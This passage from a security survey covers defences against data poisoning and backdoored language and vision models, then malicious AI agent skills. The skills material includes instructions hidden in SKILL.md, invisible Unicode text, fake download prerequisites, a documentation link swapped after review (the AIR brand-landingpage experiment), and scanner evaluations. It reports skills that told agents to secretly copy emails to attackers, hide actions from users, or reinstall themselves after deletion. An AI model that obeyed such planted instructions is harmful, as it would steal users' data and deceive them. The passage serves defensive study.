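The method for picking typical dogs picked only poisoned examples when used against *Narcissus*. This makes sense because the *Narcissus* pattern is designed to be an especially strong sign of its class. Simple measures of what is normal can therefore favour the attacker.

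META-SIFT selected no poisoned images in this test or with nine other attacks. It also selected none when only 1% of the dog images were poisoned, though a random choice of 100 would then have included only about one. I-BAU and Neural Cleanse worked slightly better with reference sets from META-SIFT than with sets known to be clean. The five runs took about 500 seconds in total, compared with 5,411 seconds to train an ordinary classifier for the spectral method.

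The method supplies only a small, clean reference set. On a collection of traffic signs attacked with *Narcissus*, it could reliably select only about 2,000 images, or 5%, which is too few to train a good classifier.

It also fails if the attacker controls half of a class. The selection was still clean with 40% of the dog pictures poisoned. With 50% poisoned, between 19% and 29% of the selected dog pictures were poisoned in the clean-label attacks. As with *Checkerboard* on ImageNet, an attacker is most likely to have that much control where users upload their own pictures.

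Zeng and colleagues also tried to disguise the poison by adding noise that lowered its loss, and META-SIFT still selected none of it. For clean-label attacks, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the noise also cut the success rate of *Narcissus* from 100% to below 10%. Nobody has ruled out a disguise that would leave a clean-label attack working.

### Training many models and letting them vote

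*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a form of partition voting that divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and uses the answer that gets the most votes. It doesn't try to find the poison. A hash, a number computed from each example's contents, determines which part the example joins. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes the method as using a fixed rule to settle ties.

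An inserted example joins only one part of the training data, so it can change only one model's vote. Suppose that 250 models classify a picture, with 150 votes for "dog", 80 for "fish" and 20 for other classes. In the worst case, each poisoned example switches one vote from "dog" to "fish" and reduces the lead of 70 by two. After 34 switches, "dog" still wins by 116 to 114, and a 35th produces a tie. Up to 34 inserted examples therefore cannot change the answer, whatever they look like.

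The guarantee covers both clean-label poison and false labels. It also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), provided the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. Altering an existing example counts as one removal and one insertion and can affect two models, so the guarantee covers only about half as many alterations as insertions or removals.

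Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. *Checkerboard* needed 20 poisoned images for its 95.72% success rate on CIFAR-10, which is more than the guarantee covers. An attack that large can still fail against the vote, but there is no proof that it will.

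The main drawback is lower accuracy. If a developer divides CIFAR-10 among 250 models, each is trained on only 200 images. When only a few models have been trained on a rare kind of image, the others also outvote them. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that defences with guarantees of this sort can cause up to ten times more errors on clean data. Training need not take much more computing, because the models split the same set of images, but every answer requires running all 250.

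The method also works on language models, at least small ones. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data used to train a one-billion-parameter model, then compared a single model with 20 that voted on each word fragment. Voting cut the success rate of an attack involving Donald Trump from 35.7% to 1.49%, and of one involving Starbucks from 24.3% to 1.56%. With that much poisoned data, all 20 models had probably trained on some of it, so the voting argument doesn't guarantee these results. The expense of running 20 copies for every user would be much harder to accept with a very large model.

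### Searching a finished language model for a trigger

People who download a model usually have to check it without its training data. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test such checks. They assumed the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but does not know the trigger or have a clean copy of the model.

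The simplest check was the most successful. The researchers took about 24,000 random word fragments and the real trigger, added each one to around 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger were more sophisticated but never found it.

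But the list of candidates always contained the trigger, so the test shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger after trying it, not that the defender would have thought to try it. Someone could go through a model's whole vocabulary, but that wouldn't include a code-formatting style or an angry tone. In one of the attacks, any discussion of a certain public figure made the model negative about that person, and Hughes and colleagues say a search through word fragments can't reveal this.

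Some models also misbehave in response to almost any fragment. In one backdoored safety classifier, 97% of the random fragments changed the verdict on harmful prompts from "unsafe" to "safe", so it meant little that the trigger ranked first. To tell triggers from fragments that merely confuse a model, the researchers measured how strongly small changes to the input affected the part of the model that produces refusals or controls tone. Planted triggers usually reduced this effect more than other fragments did, and filtering on this difference removed most of the false positives.

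The backdoored models also scored up to 10 percentage points higher or lower on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, than models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. A defender who downloads a model wouldn't normally have an unpoisoned version to compare it with.

These attacks were not clean-label, because the poisoned examples contained harmful answers, wrong verdicts or hostile descriptions that a reviewer could have noticed in the training data. The results are most relevant to someone who never had the chance to review the data.

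### Amplifying a vision-language model's mistakes

*HalluProbe* describes a check for models that write about pictures. Poisoned captions that say "dog" where the picture shows a person can make a model more likely to write "dog" about other pictures too. A clear picture normally limits this tendency, so the researchers added heavy noise to 100 ordinary photographs and exaggerated the difference between what the model would write about the noisy picture and about the original. One backdoored model then described a skier as a dog in a blue jacket.

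The program compares this description with one generated in a way that suppresses such mistakes, and collects the words that appear only in the first. These words vary from picture to picture in a clean model, but one word tends to dominate if the model has a backdoor. The program flags the model if the most common word's share is more than 2.3 percentage points above the second most common word's.

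The researchers tested three types of model and six attacks, with 24 backdoored and 24 clean models for each combination. Accuracy ranged from 87.5% to 97.9%. Overall, the program caught about 94% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged about 7% of the clean ones. If one downloaded model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 12% of the models it flagged would actually have one.

The defender needs the model's weights, clean photographs and some models with known backdoors to set the threshold, but does not need to know the trigger or the target word. All six attacks in *HalluProbe*'s main tests used false captions. In clean-label poisoning, the captions that say "dog" belong to pictures of dogs, which may leave less bias to amplify. *HalluProbe* suggests amplifying the mistakes further in that case, but does not test this. It also says that defences that monitor a model in use may work better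 against clean-label backdoors.

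## How harmful instructions and code are placed in ordinary-looking skills

A reviewer who read every file would probably find at least some of the harmful content in most of the malicious skills researchers have studied, because the attackers left it in readable text or code. But it may be three lines among hundreds, or in a file the reviewer doesn't open.

### Malicious skills in public registries

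Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 and labelled each harmful element in them, such as a command that downloads and runs outside code. They counted 632 elements, about four per skill. SKILL.md files contained 84.2% of them, scripts 8.5%, and configuration files and other sources the rest.

The share in SKILL.md is high partly because most skills have no scripts. Of the 31,132 skills in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), 88.5% had none. SKILL.md can also contain commands as well as prose, so the high share doesn't show that most attacks work by persuading the agent. Liu and colleagues classed only 209 of the 632 elements as attacks through instructions, so at least 323 of the 532 in SKILL.md were attacks of other kinds.

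One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Each impersonated a different brand and installed code from the attacker's server, while the same 26 lines in every skill assured users that their passwords were safe. This publisher's skills contained 370 of the 632 harmful elements, so the overall figures largely describe one template. But even if all 370 were in SKILL.md, 162 of the other 262 (62%) would still be there.

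Liu and colleagues found that 115 of the skills (73.2%) behaved in ways a reader could not have inferred from their public descriptions. Connections to undisclosed network addresses made up 47.2% of this behaviour, actions triggered only under certain conditions made up 18.4%, and disguised code made up only 11.0%. They conclude that comparing what a skill claims to do with what it does is more productive than looking for suspicious code patterns.

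Some of the worst skills had ordinary names like "math-calculator" and "email". Liu and colleagues also found no correlation between the length of SKILL.md and the number of harmful elements, and they conclude that filtering by name or size is useless. Their evidence on size is weaker than their evidence on names because they compared malicious skills only with one another, not with clean ones.

### The ClawHub campaign

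VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a campaign on ClawHub in early 2026. VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus programs, examined 314 skills from one user and judged all of them malicious. The skills offered many ordinary functions, including finance tracking and social media analysis.

One of these skills, "Yahoo Finance", contained almost no code, and no antivirus program flagged it. But its SKILL.md listed downloading and running another program as a required setup step. On macOS, this step used a disguised script to deliver a version of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. VirusTotal points out that users are accustomed to such steps because many legitimate skills have them.

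Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 703 malicious skills published from 50 ClawHub accounts, recovering some deleted ones from old versions of the code. Of these skills, 86.3% included a fake prerequisite, and 81% came from just two accounts. They started from public reports of malicious skills and then looked for others by the same accounts, which favours large campaigns and may miss rarer attacks by careful publishers. Pogorelec (2026) reported a later count in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*.

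### Flawed skills and malicious skills

Estimates of how many skills are unsafe range from about one in four to fewer than one in 600, mainly because they count different things. Liu and colleagues' *Agent Skills in the Wild* flagged 26.1% of skills for patterns that might be risky. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by the security company Snyk, counted critical security problems separately from confirmed malicious skills. The antivirus company ESET also separated suspicious skills from malicious ones, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

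| Source | Skills examined | Flagged as risky | Judged malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | 26.1% | not separated |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 13.4% (critical problems only) | 1.9% |
| Expert Insights, on ESET's figures | about 900,000 | about 2.8% | about 0.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 4.4% | 0.16% |

A script that reads an access key stored on the user's computer may need the key to log in to a service the user wants, or it may be stealing the key. A program that searches for known patterns will flag the script in either case. VirusTotal also found many skills that were carelessly written rather than malicious, with passwords left in the code or more permissions than they needed. It links these flaws to the habit of publishing AI-generated code quickly. An attacker might still exploit them.

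Liu and colleagues counted only skills that did something harmful in their sandbox and showed signs of deliberate abuse, so their count of 157 malicious skills is a lower bound. Snyk found a much higher share of malicious skills, perhaps because its sample included ClawHub around the time of the campaign.

### Harmful code

Guo and colleagues sort malicious skills by whether the harm lies in code, in text written for the agent, or in a combination of the two. The math-calculator skill is a simple case of harmful code. It is described as a tool for arithmetic and includes a script for doing calculations, but the script also connects to the attacker's computer and gives the attacker a command line on the user's machine. Guo and colleagues found the same code in a malicious Python package, with only the attacker's address changed.

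Someone who read only the description would see a calculator, but a programmer who opened the script would have a good chance of noticing that it gives another computer control of the machine, which a calculator has no reason to do.

An attacker can put harmful code in a new script, add a function to an existing script, insert a few lines into a working function, or write a code block in SKILL.md. A new script at least appears in the list of files. To find a few lines inside a working function, a reviewer has to read the function and understand what each part is for.

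Fifteen of Liu and colleagues' 157 skills also disguised their code, usually by encoding it as a string of characters that looks meaningless. One was described as a tool for handling PowerPoint files but tried to open a remote connection every 30 seconds. Reviewers can't tell what encoded code does without decoding it, but they can see that it is encoded, which is suspicious in a tool for making slides.

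### Harmful instructions

A skill's text alone can be harmful, without any code. The "email" skill that Liu and colleagues found contained instructions to send the attacker a blind copy of messages and not mention it to the user. Another skill, for the messaging service Slack, barred the agent from asking the user questions. A third was described as making AI more truthful, but it overrode the agent's other instructions.

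These instructions were in ordinary English. Liu and colleagues point out that a human developer who read them would not follow them, but an agent may. Attempts to hide what a skill does from the user can help a reviewer spot it, because a legitimate skill rarely needs to do this. Review is harder if the attacker adds only one to three sentences to a useful skill, or gives the whole skill a plausible purpose that requires the harmful step. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) also found skills that change what the agent will do in later sessions, so the harm can continue after the original task ends.

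Code and instructions overlap, since a sentence that tells an agent to run a program could reasonably count as either. Guo and colleagues use a Google Workspace skill with a fake prerequisite as an example of prompt injection, yet they also say that prompt injection is almost absent from their 703 published skills, most of which had a fake prerequisite.

Different ways of counting also explain why manipulative text seems much more common in Liu and colleagues' data, where it makes up a third of the harmful elements. They gave each skill several labels, while Guo and colleagues assigned each skill to one kind of attack. In many of the skills with several labels, the manipulative text supported another attack by discouraging the agent from alerting the user while commands elsewhere in the skill stole passwords.

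### Harm split between text and code

In a split attack, the agent follows instructions in SKILL.md to prepare something, such as a settings file, which a script then uses to cause harm. Many harmless skills also save and read settings, so a reviewer who checks SKILL.md and the script separately may find nothing wrong with either. To see the harm, the reviewer has to work out what the agent will put in the settings file and what the script will do with it.

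One skill in Liu and colleagues' collection came close to this. It copied a legitimate PowerPoint skill and added three lines to the original 484. The new lines instructed the agent to run a backup script, which silently uploaded the user's files to an outside server. A backup step looks sensible on a quick reading, and although the upload is suspicious, many backup programs also upload files. The reviewer has to notice that the server doesn't belong to the user and that nobody asked for a backup. Comparing the copy with the original would reveal the added lines immediately, much as students detected altered pictures more reliably when they could see the originals.

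Guo and colleagues also tested how reliably each kind of attack works. They had a language model write malicious skills, ran each one with a coding agent in a sandbox, and let the model revise the failures up to three times. The model produced a skill that passed the test for 94.5% of attacks in code, 91.9% of split attacks and 75.8% of attacks in text. The figure for text attacks overstates their success, because they also passed if the agent noticed the malicious instruction and refused to follow it.

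The text attacks passed 88.2% of the time when they contained instructions to take a concrete action, such as sending files, and 72.0% of the time when they were meant to change the agent's role, goals or answers. This may help explain why so many real attackers ask for a download.

### What a person sees and what the agent reads

SKILL.md is written in Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings, lists and links. Most people read the formatted page that websites usually make from it, but an agent normally receives the original text.

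The formatted page can differ from the original file because Markdown allows comments, which are passages between special markers that a browser leaves out of the page. Developers use comments for reminders and notes to each other, but an attacker can use one to give instructions to the agent. These instructions are visible as ordinary text only in the original file.

Invisible characters are harder to find. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that correspond to ordinary letters but most programs don't display. *Scary Agent Skills*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, reports a test that used such characters to add an instruction to an existing skill. When a user invoked the skill with Claude, the agent followed the instruction. According to the post, success still depends heavily on the model, although researchers had reported the problem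 to all the major AI companies several times over two years.

Opening the original file in an ordinary text editor may not help, because the editor may not show the characters either. Even a careful reviewer will probably miss the instruction by reading alone. A program can find the characters easily, since long runs of them have almost no legitimate use.

Hidden instructions seem to be uncommon in the malicious skills that researchers have studied. Liu and colleagues classified only 16 of the 632 harmful elements in their study (2.5%) as hidden instructions, a category that includes comments and invisible characters. But attackers still use the method. VirusTotal published *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) in October, alongside its analysis of 35,878 skills.

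Most hidden text is harmless. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined two million README files, which introduce software projects and which coding agents often read, and found hidden text in 5.1% of them. After duplicates and very short passages were removed, a language model judged the remaining 127,995 passages. It flagged 1,528, or 1.2%, as able to steer an agent, including some with no malicious purpose. A reviewer who treated every hidden comment as an attack would therefore almost always be wrong. Software can instead display the comments alongside the visible text so that a person can judge them.

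### What a careful reader could find

The next table sorts these placements by what someone would have to do to find the harm.

| Where the harm is | Example | How to find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In readable text or code | The email instructions, the calculator's script | Read every file, including the scripts |
| In the original text only | Comments, invisible characters | Open the original file and search it for characters that the editor doesn't show |
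| Across two files | A settings file that a script later uses | Follow what the agent and the script pass to each other |
| Outside the package | The program behind a fake prerequisite | Obtain and examine the program itself |

A programmer can realistically read every file in one skill. The skills in *Agent Skills in the Wild* averaged 287 lines, which a programmer could read in a few minutes if most of those lines were prose. But a registry with tens of thousands of skills can't realistically have someone read every file, and many users can't read code.

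The ClawHub campaign belongs in both the first row and the last. Its harmful program was outside the package, but the instruction to download it was plainly visible in SKILL.md. A reviewer who refused any skill that requires an unfamiliar download could have rejected it without examining the program, though that rule would also exclude some legitimate skills. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes a later version of the campaign, with more than 40 skills, that moved the harmful material to convincing fake websites. This left even less for a reviewer to find in the files.

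Some packages contain a harmful compiled file, which computers can run but people can't easily read. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (November 2026) reported on copies of popular coding skills that came with a Windows program. The company AIR Security found the files in 487 public code repositories, most of them copies of other repositories. The program was a genuine updater for the text editor Notepad++, with a valid digital signature from its maker, but it loaded a malicious component that the attacker had put in the same folder. Both files were compiled, and a reviewer who checked the updater's signature would have found nothing wrong with it. The best visible clue was that a set of instructions for writing code included a Windows program.

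## Skills that are harmless when reviewed and harmful later

A reviewer usually checks a skill once, but an agent may use it for months. In that time, the skill's publisher can change what it does, and so can anyone who controls a web page the agent reads while using it. In 2026, the security company AIR tried this on real users with a skill called brand-landingpage.

### The brand-landingpage experiment

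Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of AIR described the experiment in a report, *The Story of Skills*, on 22 June 2026. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) retells their account and follows the traces the skill left on the code-hosting site GitHub. AIR says the preparation took less than an hour.

The *brand-landingpage* skill was for people who want a web page to promote a product. An agent that loads it interviews the user about the brand, then has Google's design tool Stitch generate the page. Its text is long and competent. It divides the work into five phases, gives conditions for moving from one to the next, refers to three supporting files and explains how to resume after an interruption.

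AIR then needed people to trust the skill. According to The Hacker News, AIR submitted it to a GitHub repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. The submission was a pull request, a proposed change that a repository's maintainers can accept or reject, and they accepted it after a few days. AIR also ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

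To install Stitch's software kit, the agent had to follow online documentation at an address that AIR controlled. At first, the link led to Google's genuine documentation. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR swapped in a page with instructions for the agent to download and run a script, which required no change to the skill itself.

The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used these addresses to count about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. AIR sells security products for agents, and nobody else has confirmed the figure. Public install counts are of the same order of magnitude. One listing of *brand-landingpage* showed 20,200 installs in May, and skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) showed 39,900 in November. But an agent can have the skill installed without running the script, and according to FAUN.dev's *Skill Issues*, a summary of research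 by Orca Security, anyone could inflate the install counts in one skills marketplace without logging in.

The stars were even weaker evidence. An early copy, listed in skills.sh's *brand-landingpage*, had two stars and 64 installs a week. After the maintainers accepted the pull request, the same text appeared with about 36,000 stars, because the registry shows the star count for the whole repository. Most of those stars predated the skill's addition to the repository.

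### One false address

Of the known skill attacks, brand-landingpage most resembles a clean-label image, because nearly everything in it was correct. It told the agent to rely on the current documentation instead of its memory, which is sensible for a new product. It also told the agent to install missing software, handle the technical setup without troubling the user and keep the access key off the screen. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write the same guide: "None of it would have to change if the skill meant no harm."

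The only false detail was the link's domain, which contained Stitch's name but belonged to AIR. Google hosts Stitch on its own domain. The link was also at the end of a long file, far from the setup instructions that depended on it.

Reviewers also could not rely on the clues that expose cruder skills. The "email" skill that Liu and colleagues found hid from the user that it copied messages, whereas brand-landingpage withheld only installation details and a secret key.

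Unlike a clean-label image, brand-landingpage made a false claim that a reviewer could look up. A reviewer who knew that Google did not own the domain could have rejected the skill without understanding anything else about it.

### What the automated checks found

Several services have published verdicts on the skill or a close variant. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026) is an automated audit shown on skills.sh, and the same service later audited the copy in the large repository. ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026) reports the registry's own scan of the variant. Tessl's *brand-landingpage* listing includes a Snyk security scan.

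| Date in 2026 | What the service checked | Service | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 April | Variant with a different false address | ClawHub | Suspicious, medium confidence |
| 23 April | Early copy with two stars | Gen Agent Trust Hub | Safe |
| 2 May | Copy in the large repository | Gen Agent Trust Hub | Safe |
| On display in December | Copy in the large repository | Snyk, shown by Tessl | Passed, no findings |

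In its April audit, Gen Agent Trust Hub described the false address as "the vendor's domain" and the installation as a standard setup procedure. It probably inferred the owner from the name, as a hurried person might. Its May audit noted that the agent would install the kit but did not discuss the address. Both audits also covered prompt injection, but they listed only the user's answers to the interview questions as a route and omitted the web page that the agent was supposed to trust over its own memory.

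ClawHub listed the skill it flagged under the title "Brand Frontend". A listing with the same title on another site, Implexa's *Brand Frontend*, reproduces the skill's text. That text is nearly identical to that of AIR's skill and uses the internal name brand-landingpage, but its documentation links point to a different lookalike domain. So it is not the same file, though it could be an earlier draft by AIR or somebody else's adaptation.

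ClawHub's scanner flagged the skill because it needed an access key that the listing did not declare and could install software from an unspecified source, but it did not flag that domain. A legitimate skill with an incomplete listing might have received the same verdict. Still, anyone who followed ClawHub's advice to install the kit themselves, after checking that it came from an official source, would have avoided the false documentation.

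AIR claimed that the skill passed every scanner it was tested on, namely Cisco's, NVIDIA's and the ones built into skills.sh, so ClawHub's verdict does not contradict the claim. But The Next Web's headline, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, is too broad, because another scanner had flagged almost the same text two months before AIR published its report.

The pass on Tessl is harder to excuse because it was still displayed more than five months after AIR had explained the trick. Snyk's published checks include downloads from unknown domains and unverifiable dependencies. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes a dependency check of this kind as a search for outside addresses that could control an agent's behaviour while it runs, which fits this link well. Perhaps the scanner did not treat a documentation page as a dependency.

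Tessl also scored the skill 94% for the quality of its writing and structure. The review approved of the skill leaving technical details to the linked documentation. That was fair by the standards of good skill writing, but the attack depended on the skill doing this.

### What a human reviewer needed to know

A reviewer who does not know offhand where Google hosts Stitch can still catch the false address by finding the official documentation and comparing the two addresses, which would take a minute or two. Hoppe is therefore too pessimistic in thinking that such a reviewer has no chance of noticing it. But the reviewer has to think of checking, and nothing else in the skill looks wrong enough to prompt that.

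Opening the link might only have reassured the reviewer, since at the time it led to Google's real documentation. A sandbox test before the swap would also have shown an agent following genuine instructions. The reviewer needed to ask who could change the page later, and could not have learned that from the page's contents or the agent's behaviour. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's documentation warns about skills that fetch outside addresses for this reason.

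A workable rule is to treat any page the agent must obey as part of the skill, and to find out who owns it. Ory's *From Static Skill Scans to Runtime Agent Control* credits AIR with a similar point, that a skill's real content includes the web resources it refers to. The rule would have been easy to apply to brand-landingpage, which had only two documentation links, both on the same domain. Checking a skill that sends the agent to dozens of sites, or tells it to search the web for instructions, would take much longer.

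At least one review failed, since the maintainers accepted a pull request that contained the false address in plain text. The acceptance does not show how carefully they read the file, whether they opened the link or whether they considered who owned the domain. A maintainer checking whether the skill was useful and well organised had good reason to accept it. The case is therefore good evidence that acceptance into a popular repository does not mean anyone has checked a skill for attacks. It is only weak evidence about what such a check would have caught.

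### Skills altered after people installed them

Criminals have also exploited the time between review and use. On 6 August 2026, Zenity (2026), another company that sells security for agents, announced that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries. One went undetected for several months, collecting more than 250,000 installs and reaching a popular registry's top 150.

The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a campaign that Zenity uncovered on skills.sh. Attackers copied real skills and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless at first and attracted installs. The attackers later added instructions for agents to collect passwords and access keys and send them to the attackers' servers. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* gives a longer list of targets,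 including database logins and cloud system settings.

One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity stresses that this is a count of downloads, not victims. The figure does not measure how many users received the altered version or had their passwords stolen.

Before the change, the copies contained no harmful instructions, and the misleading name was the only warning sign a reviewer could have found. A second review after the change would have been much more useful, because the attackers put the new instructions in the skill itself. A reviewer could have found them by comparing the old and new versions and reading only the changed lines. The same comparison would have found nothing in brand-landingpage, where only the web page changed. Similarly, pinning can keep an altered version of a skill off a user's machine but can't prevent changes to a page that the skill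 links to.

Registries and users do not always recheck a skill after it changes. In the marketplace that Orca Security studied, security scans ran when a publisher created a skill and when it reached certain levels of popularity, according to FAUN.dev. Users could update all their skills at once without reviewing each one. A change that no person or program had examined could therefore reach people who had installed the harmless version.

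Removing a skill from a registry does not remove the copies users have already installed. After Zenity reported the campaign, GitHub and Vercel, the company that runs skills.sh, took down the skills within 12 hours, but users still had to delete installed copies by hand. Deletion may not always be simple, because Zenity found one malicious skill that contained a command for the agent to change its own standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if the user deleted it.

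### Links that change owners

A skill can also become dangerous even if its author is honest and never changes it. If a skill links to a web address whose owner stops renewing it, someone else can register the address and decide what agents find there. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, AIR's later research, called SkillJacking, identified 925 live skills that relied on dead links for software or instructions. AIR registered the addresses and took control of about 134,000 agents that had installed the skills.

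Sequoia Capital is an investor in AIR, and AIR released its own scanner for skills on the same day as the research. "Took control" may overstate what happened. The new owner of an address linked from an installed skill can influence an agent only if the agent uses the skill, opens the link and follows what it finds there. The 134,000 are probably best read as agents that AIR could have reached.

A reviewer who checked one of these skills when it was new might have found nothing false in it. The instructions could have been sensible and the address could have belonged to the right company, in which case the skill would have passed even the ownership check that would have exposed brand-landingpage. After the address lapses, a reviewer has a better chance of catching the problem because the link no longer works, but that chance disappears when a new owner puts up a convincing page.

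Some addresses in skills already lead to scams. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security into domains that authors use as stand-ins in examples. These domains appeared in 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub. The redirects were cloaked, meaning that the sites showed different pages to different visitors, and the researchers observed them on macOS. A reviewer who opened the same link on another system might have seen nothing wrong.

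The brand-landingpage skill could itself become harmful after review. Hoppe found it still in the repository in September, and skills.sh still listed it in November. Its safety depends on what AIR does with the domain. If AIR lets the registration lapse, a stranger could register it and control the page those agents have been told to trust.

### Checking what the agent does

Another approach is to check each action when the agent attempts it. Ory sells software that compares an agent's commands, file changes and web requests with a list of permissions before they run. A company could let an agent create files for a landing page but require a person's approval before it runs a downloaded script. This would work no matter when the linked page changed.

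It would not necessarily have stopped AIR. The genuine Stitch kit also had to be installed, so blocking every installation would have made the legitimate version of the skill useless. If the agent had asked for approval instead, the user would have seen a request to install software for a skill that openly required it. The advertisement had targeted marketers and designers, many of whom would probably have agreed. Ory also acknowledges that its software can block an action only if the agent's software supports blocking, and that actions go ahead if the permission service is unreachable.

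## How well scanners, sandbox tests and human reviewers identify malicious skills

Few published skills are malicious, and many legitimate ones contain the same commands as malicious ones. Liu and colleagues therefore used two automated checks to narrow down their 98,380 skills, then had people decide which of the remaining ones were malicious.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

The first check searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as commands that download and run outside code. Text-matching rules worked for scripts, but harmful instructions can be worded in any way, so the check also used the language model GPT-5.2 to examine each SKILL.md. The check flagged 4,287 skills.

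The second check ran those skills in the sandbox with the planted passwords, three to five times each. A model wrote a typical, an unusual and a hostile request for every skill. In 762 cases the skill did something suspicious, such as contacting an address not mentioned in its documentation or trying to gain extra permissions.

Two of the researchers then independently reviewed all 762 skills. They read the sandbox logs, inspected the flagged code and compared what each skill did with what its documentation described. Each gave a verdict and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. A skill counted as malicious only if both reviewers called it malicious with confidence of at least 2, and 157 skills met that standard.

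| Step completed | Skills remaining | Share later confirmed as malicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Pattern search | 4,287 | 3.7% |
| Sandbox test | 762 | 20.6% |

The two checks reduce the number of skills that need human review by a factor of about 129. If a review takes 15 minutes, one person would need about 190 hours for the 762 skills and nearly 25,000 hours for the whole collection.

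Pattern matching alone had a precision of 3.7%. Liu and colleagues calculate that Cisco's Skill Scanner, which also matches patterns, would have had a precision of at most 1.1% on their collection, even if it had caught every malicious skill. The scanner flagged made-up passwords in test files and routine clean-up commands.

The reviewers cleared 605 of the 762 skills. Most of these were legitimate security tools, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's defences. The sandbox could record that a skill had contacted an unfamiliar server, but a person had to decide whether that contact was justified.

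The reviewers agreed 94.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. They disagreed about nine skills and settled each case only after examining more evidence, such as recordings of network traffic that showed a password leaving the machine. The agreement rate and the number of disagreements don't quite match, because 94.5% agreement on 762 skills would leave about 42 disagreements. Nine disagreements would fit a set of about 160 skills, so the percentage may cover only part of the review.

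Liu and colleagues report 99.6% precision for the full procedure, but they measured it on an easy test set. The 150 malicious skills came from the 157 that the procedure had already confirmed, and the 150 clean skills came from those that had matched no pattern. This left out legitimate security tools, which are hard to tell apart from malicious skills. The registries later removed all 157 skills, which is better evidence, although the researchers had sent them evidence against each one.

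### What the procedure missed

To estimate recall, two researchers read a random sample of 413 of the 4,130 skills that the pattern search had flagged but the full procedure had not confirmed. Of the sampled skills, 1.9% were attacks that the sandbox had missed because they needed several sessions to do harm. Across all 4,130 skills, that would be about 78 attacks. Another 4.9% were legitimate security tools. The remaining 93.2% had behavior that would occur only under conditions the 60-second test never met, such as a certain date or a particular kind of server.

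The recall estimate depends almost entirely on how many skills in that last group were malicious. The procedure caught 67% of malicious skills (157 of about 235) if none of them were, and about 4% if all of them were. The paper calls them "dormant malware" in an appendix, but nobody saw them do any harm. The paper also argues that patterns can't establish intent, so it is hard to believe that nearly every skill with a suspicious pattern is an attack. Neither figure counts any attacks among the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

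### Twelve detectors on the same skills

Guo and colleagues compared nine existing tools in 12 configurations. They tested them on 3,944 malicious skills, including their 703 published ones and 3,214 that a language model wrote. For clean skills, they used 4,000 of the most downloaded ones on ClawHub. The table shows five of the 12 configurations.

| Detector | Recall, all malicious skills | Recall, the 703 published ones | Clean skills flagged |
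| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentry's scanner with a language model | 98.4% | at least 92% | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Snyk's Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 (2.1%) |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 (0.1%) |

VirusTotal's recall was 66 percentage points higher on the published skills than on the full collection. Most of the published skills came from campaigns that delivered known malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered it. It caught only 9.1% of the published skills that stole passwords or keys directly. A buyer who tested VirusTotal only on published attacks would therefore greatly overestimate its recall. Guo and colleagues rank VirusTotal in the top two on published skills, but their breakdown by type of attack implies that Sentry's scanner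 caught at least 92% of them.

VirusTotal's count of four false alarms also makes it look more accurate than it is, because all the clean skills had already passed ClawHub's screening. That screening includes VirusTotal, according to *The sorry state of skill distribution*, by the security company Trail of Bits.

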